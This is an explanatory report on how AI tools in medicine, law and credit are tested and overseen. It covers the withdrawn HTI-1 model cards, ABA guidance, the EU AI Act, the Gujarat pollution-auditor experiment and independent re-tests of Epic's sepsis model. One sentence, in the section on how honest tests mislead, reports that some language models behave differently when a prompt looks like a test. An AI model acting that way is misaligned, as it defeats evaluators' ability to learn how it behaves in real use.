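A hospital that buys exempt software needs another way to find out how the vendor tested it. From January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 required companies that sell record systems to disclose a good deal about their predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software, issued the rule. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

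For each predictive tool in its certified product, such as a sepsis alert, the company had to supply 31 pieces of information, which became known as a model card. They included who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it was for, its known risks, its training data, its test results and the plans for monitoring it. The company also had to analyse and reduce the tool's risks. ONC set no minimum standard for performance, so a company with a poor tool could comply by disclosing its poor test results.

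The duty had other gaps. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), required access only for "a limited set of identified users", which need not include the nurses who respond to an alert. Vendors had to report how well a tool did on test data from the same source as its training data. But they could mark as unavailable its results on data from elsewhere, its results on local data, and evidence about outcomes such as deaths. A vendor could therefore complete its card with only in-house results, on the kind of data most likely to make the model look good.

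In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the model card in its HTI-5 rule. ONC said it had "no publicly available evidence" that the cards had improved care, for example by leading hospitals to remove deficient algorithms or test them on local data (Healthcare Dive, 2025). The lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that the cards failed, because the requirement was less than a year old and a hospital that rejects a tool after reading its card has little reason to say so publicly.

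ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria in its certification programme but removed 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). But it removed the model card and developers' risk-management duties for AI as planned, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The whole rule is estimated to save $1.55 billion. Most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

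By then ONC had added that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and for federal anti-discrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the change, reports that a large majority of commenters opposed it. Some said the main readers were a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams, who could use the card to question a vendor before purchase and to check its promises afterwards. ONC's point about clinicians does not address that use, and the FDA cannot ensure the safety of software it does not review. The anti-discrimination rules still apply, but they mainly concern how the hospital uses a tool.

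Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and to ask for them again with every update. That should work for a large hospital system, but a small rural hospital may have no choice of vendor and little bargaining power.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, is using its power as a customer to press AI vendors to comply. It is running a pilot in which six vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months it sent compliance demands to four of them over problems including late decisions and apparently wrong denials. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62 per cent of requests, which rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them.

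### What the Joint Commission asks of hospitals

Because vendors disclose less, more depends on hospitals' own testing. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospital systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The two organizations ask each hospital to put named people in charge of AI, find out how a vendor tested its tool, and check that the tests are relevant to the hospital's own patients. They also ask the hospital to keep monitoring the tool afterward, most closely where it influences clinical decisions.

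For the sepsis alert, this might mean a trial in which nobody acts on the scores. The hospital chooses how many missed cases and false alarms it will accept. Because it has its patients' records, it can test the product it will use at the threshold it will set, which the vendor and the FDA cannot easily do. Surveys suggest many hospitals don't test this thoroughly.

The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing accreditation. The two organisations said they would later publish practical playbooks and offer a voluntary certification. Medicare accepts accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal standards, so the Joint Commission could hold hospitals to account for testing AI if it made the guidance compulsory. This accountability would not be public, because the guidance encourages hospitals to report AI safety problems confidentially. Confidentiality may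 produce franker reports, but it prevents patients from seeing which hospital had the problem.

### The lawyer's duty to check

A company can sell an AI legal research assistant in the United States without showing anyone how often it invents cases. Authorities instead regulate the lawyers who use it. In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512, which explains how its model rules of professional conduct apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand what a tool can and cannot do, protect clients' confidential information, supervise colleagues who use the tool, and check its output before relying on it.

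How much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already read a smaller set, compared it with the tool's summaries and found the summaries accurate. An in-house test can therefore replace some of the review that a lawyer would otherwise owe the client. Yet the ABA does not say how large the smaller set should be or how many errors are too many. If a tool gets one summary in ten wrong, a lawyer who checks 20 summaries will still find no errors about 12 per cent of the time.

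The opinion is only advisory. State courts adopt and enforce their own versions of the rules, and they judge a lawyer's conduct rather than a product. A client who suspects bad work can complain to the state bar or sue for malpractice, and the lawyer might then have to explain what testing the firm did. This would be an account in Bovens's sense, but only if the client first noticed the problem.

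Judges have a more direct check, because under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began asking lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the result. Other judges issued similar orders. The federal appeals court for the region considered a rule but dropped it in 2024, after many lawyers objected that existing duties already covered the problem.

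None of these rules requires a hallucination rate for the tool. A judge or an opposing lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, which gives these rules an advantage over those for hospitals, where nobody can check a sepsis score that way. As a result, courts have sanctioned many lawyers for invented citations. But most legal work never reaches a judge, and if the tool misreads a clause in a lease, the client may not find out for years, if at all.

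### Authorising the service instead of the tool

Garfield.Law is an English firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its software drafts letters and court documents and guides the client through the process. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law as the first firm there to provide legal services through AI.

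The SRA authorises every law firm, but in this case it also asked how the software would work and how the firm would check quality, keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and manage hallucinations. The software cannot propose case law, the task in which invented citations are most likely, and it takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are accountable for what it produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

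This is closer to FDA review than anything the ABA offers, since a regulator questioned the firm before it took clients and could have turned it down. The SRA can also impose conditions on the firm later or withdraw its authorisation. But the SRA's announcement gave no error rate or pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell how good the software had to be. The authorisation also doesn't cover AI tools in other firms, and an ordinary law firm in England can buy an AI research assistant without asking its regulator, much as an American firm can.

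Utah put more weight on what happens after launch. In August 2020 the state's Supreme Court, which regulates legal practice, opened a supervised scheme, or "sandbox", for services that the usual rules would forbid. These include firms owned by non-lawyers and software that gives legal advice without a lawyer. An applicant explains its service to a special office, which rates the risk to consumers and recommends whether the court should admit it. Riskier services face closer supervision.

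Once admitted, a provider regularly reports how many people it has served and what complaints it has received. The office looks for three kinds of harm: clients getting a poor legal result, failing to use their legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they did not need. The court can suspend or remove a provider that causes too much harm. The scheme therefore tests the system that clients actually use, partly by its results for them. Clients bear some of the risk, and complaint figures miss people who never learn that their advice was wrong. The scheme began as a two-year pilot, and the court later extended it to 2027.

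### Two routes under the EU AI Act

US rules differ by sector partly because different agencies wrote them. The EU's AI Act covers credit scoring, medical AI and tools for judges in one statute. It classes all three as high-risk, apart from some low-risk medical software, and sets similar requirements for data quality, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. A provider, roughly the developer, must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it to use, but who does the assessing differs by sector.

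For credit scoring and court tools, the provider assesses compliance with the EU AI Act itself, through a procedure called internal control. It checks its own quality management system, examines its technical file against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. A bank that builds its own credit model would follow these steps without an outside assessor. The court category covers tools that help judges or arbitrators research and apply the law, so a law firm's AI research tool would not normally be included.

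Under the EU's medical device rules, most AI that informs diagnosis or treatment, such as a sepsis alert, needs a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for the task. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical file, including the test results, and can refuse a certificate. After issuing one, it audits the manufacturer at least once a year. The AI Act adds its own requirements to this assessment instead of creating a separate one. The EU does not require outside approval for credit models, which can lead to someone being refused a mortgage.

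The EU's lawmakers explained this difference in the Act's preamble. They limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because only product safety already had experienced certifiers. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to credit scoring and court tools without a new statute. US trade associations make a similar argument about timing, but the EU has imposed binding requirements in the meantime.

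Authorities also have more power over self-assessment under the Act than over a voluntary test. They can demand the technical file and the test data, order a provider to withdraw a system, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For banks, the authority will usually be the financial supervisor. A provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes it planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA's change plans work in a similar way.

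None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and court tools, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The technical standards that would help providers show compliance were late. Notified bodies already review medical software under the device rules, so a sepsis alert still faces outside assessment. A credit model on the market before December 2027 will come under the requirements only if its design later changes significantly.

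Regulators in healthcare and law rarely repeat a test themselves, but they differ in whether they can stop a product before anyone uses it:

| Regime | Who set the pass mark? | Who sees the results? | Can an outsider repeat the test? | Can anyone stop or penalise use? | Is the tested system the one in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) | The company and FDA, by comparison with an earlier device | The FDA; the public sees a summary | Rarely; the company keeps the test data | The FDA, before and after sale | Major changes need a new review or an agreed plan |
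| US decision support outside FDA review | The vendor or hospital | The vendor, and hospitals that obtain the results | A hospital can run its own test | Mainly the hospital | Only if the hospital tests its own version |
| Legal AI tools in the US | The vendor or law firm | The vendor or firm | Others can check citations, and can test a tool if they have access | Courts and bar authorities can penalise the lawyer | The vendor may update it at any time |
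| Garfield.Law | The firm, subject to SRA approval | The firm, and the SRA on request | No public test to repeat | The SRA, before and after launch | The firm checks it, under SRA supervision |
| Utah's scheme | The court and its office, by level of harm | The office; the public sees summaries | Rarely | The court, before and after launch | Yes, since reports come from live use |
| EU internal control | The provider, within legal requirements | The provider, and authorities on request | Authorities can, with the test data | Authorities, mainly after sale | Substantial changes need a new assessment |
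| EU notified body | The manufacturer, subject to the notified body's judgement | The notified body and authorities | Rarely | The notified body, before sale; authorities afterwards | Significant changes need approval; yearly audits |

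## Theory and experiments on self-reporting and paid auditors

Regulators in finance, healthcare and law mostly read the results of tests that others have run, usually the company itself. Manufacturers choose and pay even the EU's notified bodies. Economists have studied when a seller will reveal bad results about its own product and whether an auditor will report bad results about a paying client. Most of this work concerns consumer goods or factory pollution, so how well it applies to AI varies.

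### What insiders know

A company's own testers know things that an outsider would struggle to find out. A bank's modellers know which loan applicants they dropped from the data and why. A hospital's IT staff may know that laboratory results reach the record two hours late at weekends. An outsider testing a sepsis alert on stored records would miss the delay, because by then the records look complete. A law firm knows which questions its lawyers ask, and a publisher's test set may contain few of those questions.

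Insiders can also test more often than outside auditors and repair what they find. If a tester notices an AI legal assistant citing repealed statutes, the engineers can hear about it that afternoon and try a fix the next day. An outside auditor would normally write a report first, and might not advise on the fix, to avoid later judging its own work. Speed matters most where products change quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year could miss two or three.

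Gomez and colleagues argue for internal auditors like those at banks, who in principle can see everything, including incident records, unreleased test results and code. Outside evaluators of AI companies have mostly looked at particular model capabilities and safeguards. Internal auditors could also check whether anyone can override a decision to delay a release, or whether the company follows its own safety policy.

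In the same paper, Gomez and colleagues say that keeping the work in-house protects sensitive technical information but raises more doubts about independence than hiring an outside firm. They see advantages in a mixture, with a chief auditor on the staff who brings in outside specialists and controls what each may see. They also repeat an earlier warning that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders. They compare designs by argument, so they cannot show that AI companies with internal auditors find more faults or act on them more often.

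The argument for insiders therefore concerns what they can learn. A hospital or a regulator also needs some reason to think they will report bad news.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently argued that buyers will assume the worst about anything a seller withholds. Sellers who understand this will disclose even mediocre results without a law requiring it.

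Suppose five vendors sell sepsis alerts with sensitivities of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent. Each vendor knows its own figure, and hospitals pay more for an alert that they expect to be better. If none of them publishes its figure, hospitals expect the average, 70. The vendors at 90 and 80 can charge more if they publish, so they do. The silent vendors now average 60, which gives the vendor at 70 a reason to publish. That leaves an average of 55, so the vendor at 60 publishes too. Only the vendor at 50 is still silent, and hospitals can infer from its silence that its alert is the worst.

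Economists use the term unravelling for the process in which vendors publish their test results one after another. It works for any number of vendors, because the best vendor in a silent group is better than the group's average and so gains by publishing. If the argument held for AI, a regulator could leave in-house testing largely alone, because buyers would learn the results from vendors that published and draw conclusions about those that didn't.

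The argument depends on several conditions, though. Hotz and Xiao, two economists who summarise the theory, state that buyers must be able to verify what a seller discloses and that disclosure must cost almost nothing. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information, agree on which results are better, and be sceptical enough to draw the right conclusion from silence.

In-house tests are hard to verify. If nobody can check, a vendor whose alert catches 50 per cent of cases can claim that it catches 90 per cent. More subtly, it can choose the hospitals and the threshold that produce the best figure. Unravelling then fails because the published figures no longer separate good vendors from bad ones. Outsiders who can repeat a test are useful partly because even an occasional check makes a false claim risky.

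Vendors in the middle of the market stay silent if publishing is burdensome enough. Suppose the staff time, legal advice and secrets revealed to competitors are as bad for a vendor as losing 12 points of sensitivity. The vendors at 90 and 80 still publish. The vendor at 70 would be left with the equivalent of 58 if it published, but if it stays silent, hospitals treat it as a 60, the average of the three silent vendors. Hospitals then cannot tell the vendor at 70 from the one at 50. This partly supports trade associations' concerns about the burden of disclosure, but it also means that a standard format that reduces this burden could lead more vendors to publish.

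*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a theoretical paper, explains that unravelling stops when the audience is unsure whether the speaker has the facts at all. Imagine that half of all vendors have never measured their alert's sensitivity, and that their products are average. Vendors that measured 50 or 60 can hide among them, because hospitals assume a sensitivity of about 66 for every vendor that reports nothing. That is higher than either weak vendor's real figure, so both stay silent.

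A buyer often can't tell whether a vendor tested an AI credit score on older applicants and disliked the result, or never tested it on them. The federal model card for hospital software, which ONC has now abolished, left the same doubt because vendors could mark results on outside data as unavailable. A vendor that would have to publish a bad result may also prefer not to run the test, since it can then truthfully say it has nothing to publish. Requiring vendors to register each test before running it would deal with hidden results, but not with tests that vendors choose not to run.

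The theory also assumes that buyers agree on what counts as a good result, but one hospital may want an alert that misses almost nobody, while another has too few nurses to answer the false alarms. And it applies to buyers, who can pay less or go elsewhere. Patients and loan applicants usually don't choose the system, so even perfect disclosure to the hospital or bank protects them only as far as that organisation's interests match theirs.

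### A laboratory test of the argument

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game that met most of its conditions. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for an accurate guess, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Revealing the number was free, and receivers knew that the sender had seen it. The theory therefore predicts that every sender with a number above 1 will reveal it.

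In practice, senders revealed high numbers and held back low ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence and guessed too high. On average, senders correctly predicted what receivers would do, so most of those who kept quiet were sensibly relying on the receivers' trust.

Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. A large bank that buys many credit scores gets some feedback when it later sees which borrowers default. A hospital may buy one sepsis alert in ten years and never learn how a competing product whose vendor withheld its test results would have done. Laboratory players have less at stake than a purchasing committee and no consultants to advise them, so the size of their mistake may not be the same among real buyers. But the theory failed even in a game far simpler than any software purchase, so a regulator would be unwise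 to rely on buyers to penalize vendors that withhold results.

### How an honest test can mislead

The work above concerns sellers who know the truth and choose whether to tell it. A tester can also follow every rule, publish the result and still leave readers with the wrong impression.

Selection is one way this happens. If a system that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly is tested on 400 questions drawn at random, its score will vary with the draw. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400), or 2 percentage points, so a score of 78 or 82 per cent would be unremarkable.

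Suppose the developer builds ten versions, all of them truly 80 per cent accurate, tests each on its own 400 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. The best of ten independent results is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the developer should expect to report about 83 per cent without having improved the system or misreported any result. If the pass mark is 82 per cent, a single version would pass about one time in six, but at least one of the ten would pass more than four times in five.

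The developer can easily correct this by testing the winning version again on 400 fresh questions, which brings the expected score back to 80. Using more questions from the start also helps. With 4,000 per version, the best of ten would average about 81. The effect is also smaller if all ten versions face the same questions, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together. But a reader who sees only the final report can't adjust for the effect without knowing how many versions were tested. Only insiders know that, and a bank buying a vendor's credit score may have no right to ask.

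Tests can also miss rare failures. If an AI legal assistant invents a case in one of every 100 answers, the chance that it gets through 300 test questions without inventing any is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. A partner who sees no invented cases in 300 answers can therefore rule out rates much above 1 per cent, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, but can't rule out lower rates.

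Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a system that passes *n* tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*. If lawyers at the firm ask the tool 50,000 questions a year, a rate of 1 per cent means 500 invented cases. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 answers without an invented case, and a lawyer would have to check each of them. Few pilots run nearly that many tests. For very rare and very serious failures, an organisation has to rely on other measures, such as deliberately trying to make the system fail, limiting what it may do, and watching it closely after launch.

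Both calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle in use, which often isn't true. Suppose an alert catches 90 per cent of sepsis patients who have a fever and 50 per cent of those who don't. If 80 per cent of the sepsis patients in the vendor's records had a fever, the vendor will measure a sensitivity of 82 per cent. At a hospital with many elderly patients, who are less likely to run a fever, only half the sepsis patients might have one, and the same software's sensitivity would be 70 per cent. A larger test on the vendor's records would only estimate the 82 per cent more precisely. Some language models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so even realistic cases may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

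An outside auditor can make all of these mistakes too, including using too small a sample or old records that don't resemble new patients. Independence helps with the problem that the person reporting a result may gain by making it look good. There is unusually direct evidence on this from India.

### Plants that paid their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

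The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Each audit team needed four people with suitable degrees, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. On paper, these rules were stricter than those most AI auditors face today.

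Hardly anyone believed the audit reports. Plants and auditors told researchers that a plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then roughly $200 to $300. Taking and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one, for two years from 2009. The new system had four parts:

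- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

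Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports on those plants with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

For fine particles in chimney gas, auditors under the old system reported 93 per cent of plants within the legal limit, including 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it, but the colleges found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of backcheck readings met the standard, while auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often. An auditor who invents readings has reason to put them just under the limit, because a plant that barely passes attracts less attention than one that looks very clean.

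Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a failing reading as a pass, which cut the gap from 29 points to about 5. Some false reporting continued. For fine particles, 39 per cent of auditors' readings fell in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of backchecks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that did not choose and pay them. Because the same firms reported differently under different terms, Duflo and colleagues could rule out the possibility that the new system had just attracted more honest firms.

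The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants, including those that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that the team belongs to, reports a 28 per cent fall. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

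The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up but most of the others had not, because the dirtiest had more reason to fear what the regulator would do with honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

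The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, since an auditor whose work nobody checks could just keep the extra money. Backchecks alone might also be weak, because an auditor that wants a plant's business next year still gains from a reputation for leniency.

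In each of the two years, about 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit, although the regulator could close them for it. The new system did not change this, and the authors suspect that the worst polluters were among those most likely not to file. That fits the disclosure argument, except that plants often seem to have gone unpunished for not filing.

The regulator adopted the main idea statewide in a reform that 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, dates to 23 January 2015. Since March of that year, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. J-PAL describes the rollout but does not measure its effect on reporting. The researchers had warned that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with auditors.

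### Doubling the inspections

The same team also tested whether more visits from the regulator's own inspectors would help. They hired recently retired officials from the regulator and sent them to a random half of a larger group of plants. This raised the average from about two inspections a year to four, according to a preliminary account in the team's report for 3ie, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

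*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reported the full results. Compliance rose only slightly, probably because the extra inspections went to plants chosen at random. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on the ones they suspected most. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The researchers estimated from a statistical model that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as one chosen at random.

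Assigning auditors at random helped in one experiment because it broke the tie between auditor and client, but randomly choosing which plants to inspect hurt in the other because it ignored what officials already knew about them. For AI, the second result supports spending more effort on riskier models, as Canada's bank supervisor expects, if the supervisor has good information about which models are risky. Under the Canadian rules, the bank supplies the risk rating. In Gujarat, even the regulator's information was poor, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

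### From factory emissions to AI

The Gujarat auditors were third parties, so the experiment did not test self-assessment directly. A company's own testers rely on it for their whole salary, not just one fee, so they probably have at least as much reason to please it, though they may also care more about whether the product works. The finding applies most directly to outsiders whom a company selects and pays, such as the consultants who validate a bank's models and the notified bodies that certify medical software in the EU, both discussed in earlier sections. Certificates, qualifications and limits on repeat business did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so there is some reason to doubt similar safeguards for AI auditors until someone checks the auditors' reports against fresh measurements.

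The Gujarat experiment changed the answers to two of the five questions. Outsiders had rarely repeated the readings, and the auditor's income had depended on the plant. Fixing those two things was enough to improve the reports because the law already set the pass mark, and the regulator already received the results and could close a plant. Many AI tests lack those conditions. For example, a bank sets its own threshold for an acceptable model, and US supervisors now have less power to act on weak validation that has not threatened the bank's finances. More accurate reports might change little there, just as they changed little at the Gujarat plants that faced only mild penalties.

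Backchecks should transfer fairly well to AI testing. A supervisor could pick one in five of the tests that a bank reports, ask for the data and have them rerun. Since the bank would not know which tests would be picked, it would have to do all of them properly. Surprise also matters, because plants in Gujarat knew the date of an audit in advance and could switch on their filters for the day, much as a vendor can tune a product to a test it has seen before. Unannounced tests and continuous monitoring of the live system would catch some of this. Gujarat has since moved towards continuous monitoring, with devices that send live readings of particles from chimneys.

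Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy. A pollution audit took about three days a year and cost under $1,000 even at the higher fee. Someone auditing a hospital's software or a large language model may need weeks to understand it, and few people have the skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. Random assignment also adds a security risk, because each new auditor is another outsider with access to patient records or a developer's code. Some proposals for AI auditing would change who pays the auditor without assigning auditors at random.

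The results also come from a particular setting. Most of the plants made textiles, and the regulator was willing to impose harsh penalties, having cut off the electricity or water of about one in ten plants the year before. The authors caution that the results may not hold for other industries or countries, but they think the same conflict of interest exists in every market where the audited party hires the auditor. The argument is plausible beyond auditing, since some banks have understated the risk estimates that determine their own capital requirements.

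The most important difference is that emissions have an agreed measure. The limit for fine particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and backcheckers sampled the same chimney with the same equipment. If their readings were far apart and kept differing in the same direction, somebody was probably cheating. Without an agreed measure, the researchers could not have detected false reports or paid for accurate ones.

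Some AI failures are nearly as easy to check. An auditor can find out whether a case cited by a legal assistant exists, or whether a borrower defaulted within a year. A scheme like Gujarat's could work for these failures with few changes. But two careful lawyers can disagree about whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it, and two doctors can disagree about whether a patient had sepsis or some other infection.

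People disagree about how to measure unfair treatment. Suppose a credit model approves 90 per cent of the applicants who would repay in each of two groups, and nobody else. It treats the groups equally by that measure. But if 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other would repay, it approves 72 per cent of the first group and 54 per cent of the second, which is unequal by a measure that regulators also use. If an auditor reported the first comparison and a backchecker reported the second, they would seem to contradict each other, though both had counted correctly. Paying the auditor to match the backchecker would then reward agreement rather than accuracy. Somebody with authority has to choose the measure first. If the company chooses it, an independent auditor can only confirm that the company met its own standard.

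## Independent re-tests of systems in use

The best-known gap between the developer's and independent tests of a medical AI system involves the Epic Sepsis Model. Doctors use several definitions of sepsis, and the choice of definition explains much of the gap. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software, released the first version of the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model recalculated each patient's risk score about every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score passed a chosen threshold.

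### The first version at Michigan

Tests at three sites gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Epic's documentation, which is open only to institutions with access to its systems. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report this range in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which compares Epic's results with those of outside researchers.

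Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested the model on their own patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Their data covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7 per cent). The AUC was 0.63, so the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63 times in 100.

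With the threshold at a score of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and 6,128 of the 35,903 without it. Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays, or about one in eight, therefore involved sepsis. If staff had picked patients at random, they would have been right 7 per cent of the time.

Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, 183 had not already received timely antibiotics. Because the model also flagged other patients incorrectly, staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

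Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It also said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team but not ward doctors and nurses. However, the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. A higher one would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and would not have changed the AUC.

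Epic argued more convincingly that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might have missed. Early treatment saves lives, but whether finding these patients justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on what else the staff could have done with the time those alerts took.

### Why the two figures differed

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to two of Epic's choices. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded alerts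 that came after a clinician had intervened.

The timing of an alert matters because the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00, and the patient's score crosses the threshold at 10:15. A tester who counts that alert would record a correct prediction, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. A later Michigan study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), supports this. Researchers calculated the AUC in three ways from the first version's scores for 77,000 adults. It was 0.87, higher than Epic's own range, when they used scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria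 for sepsis, and to 0.53, little better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

The patients and the software were the same each time. Epic could therefore have reported its figure honestly and still misled a hospital that wanted an early warning. An auditor who repeated Epic's test with Epic's definitions might well have confirmed the result.

The model's first version also performed poorly outside Michigan. In a study of nine hospitals in one network, its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to data in Patel and colleagues' review, so every hospital fell below Epic's range. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital with such patients could not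 have learned that the model did worse for hospitals like it from an average across Epic's three test sites.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic began work on this version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study did not start the project, though it may have affected the result. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own records.

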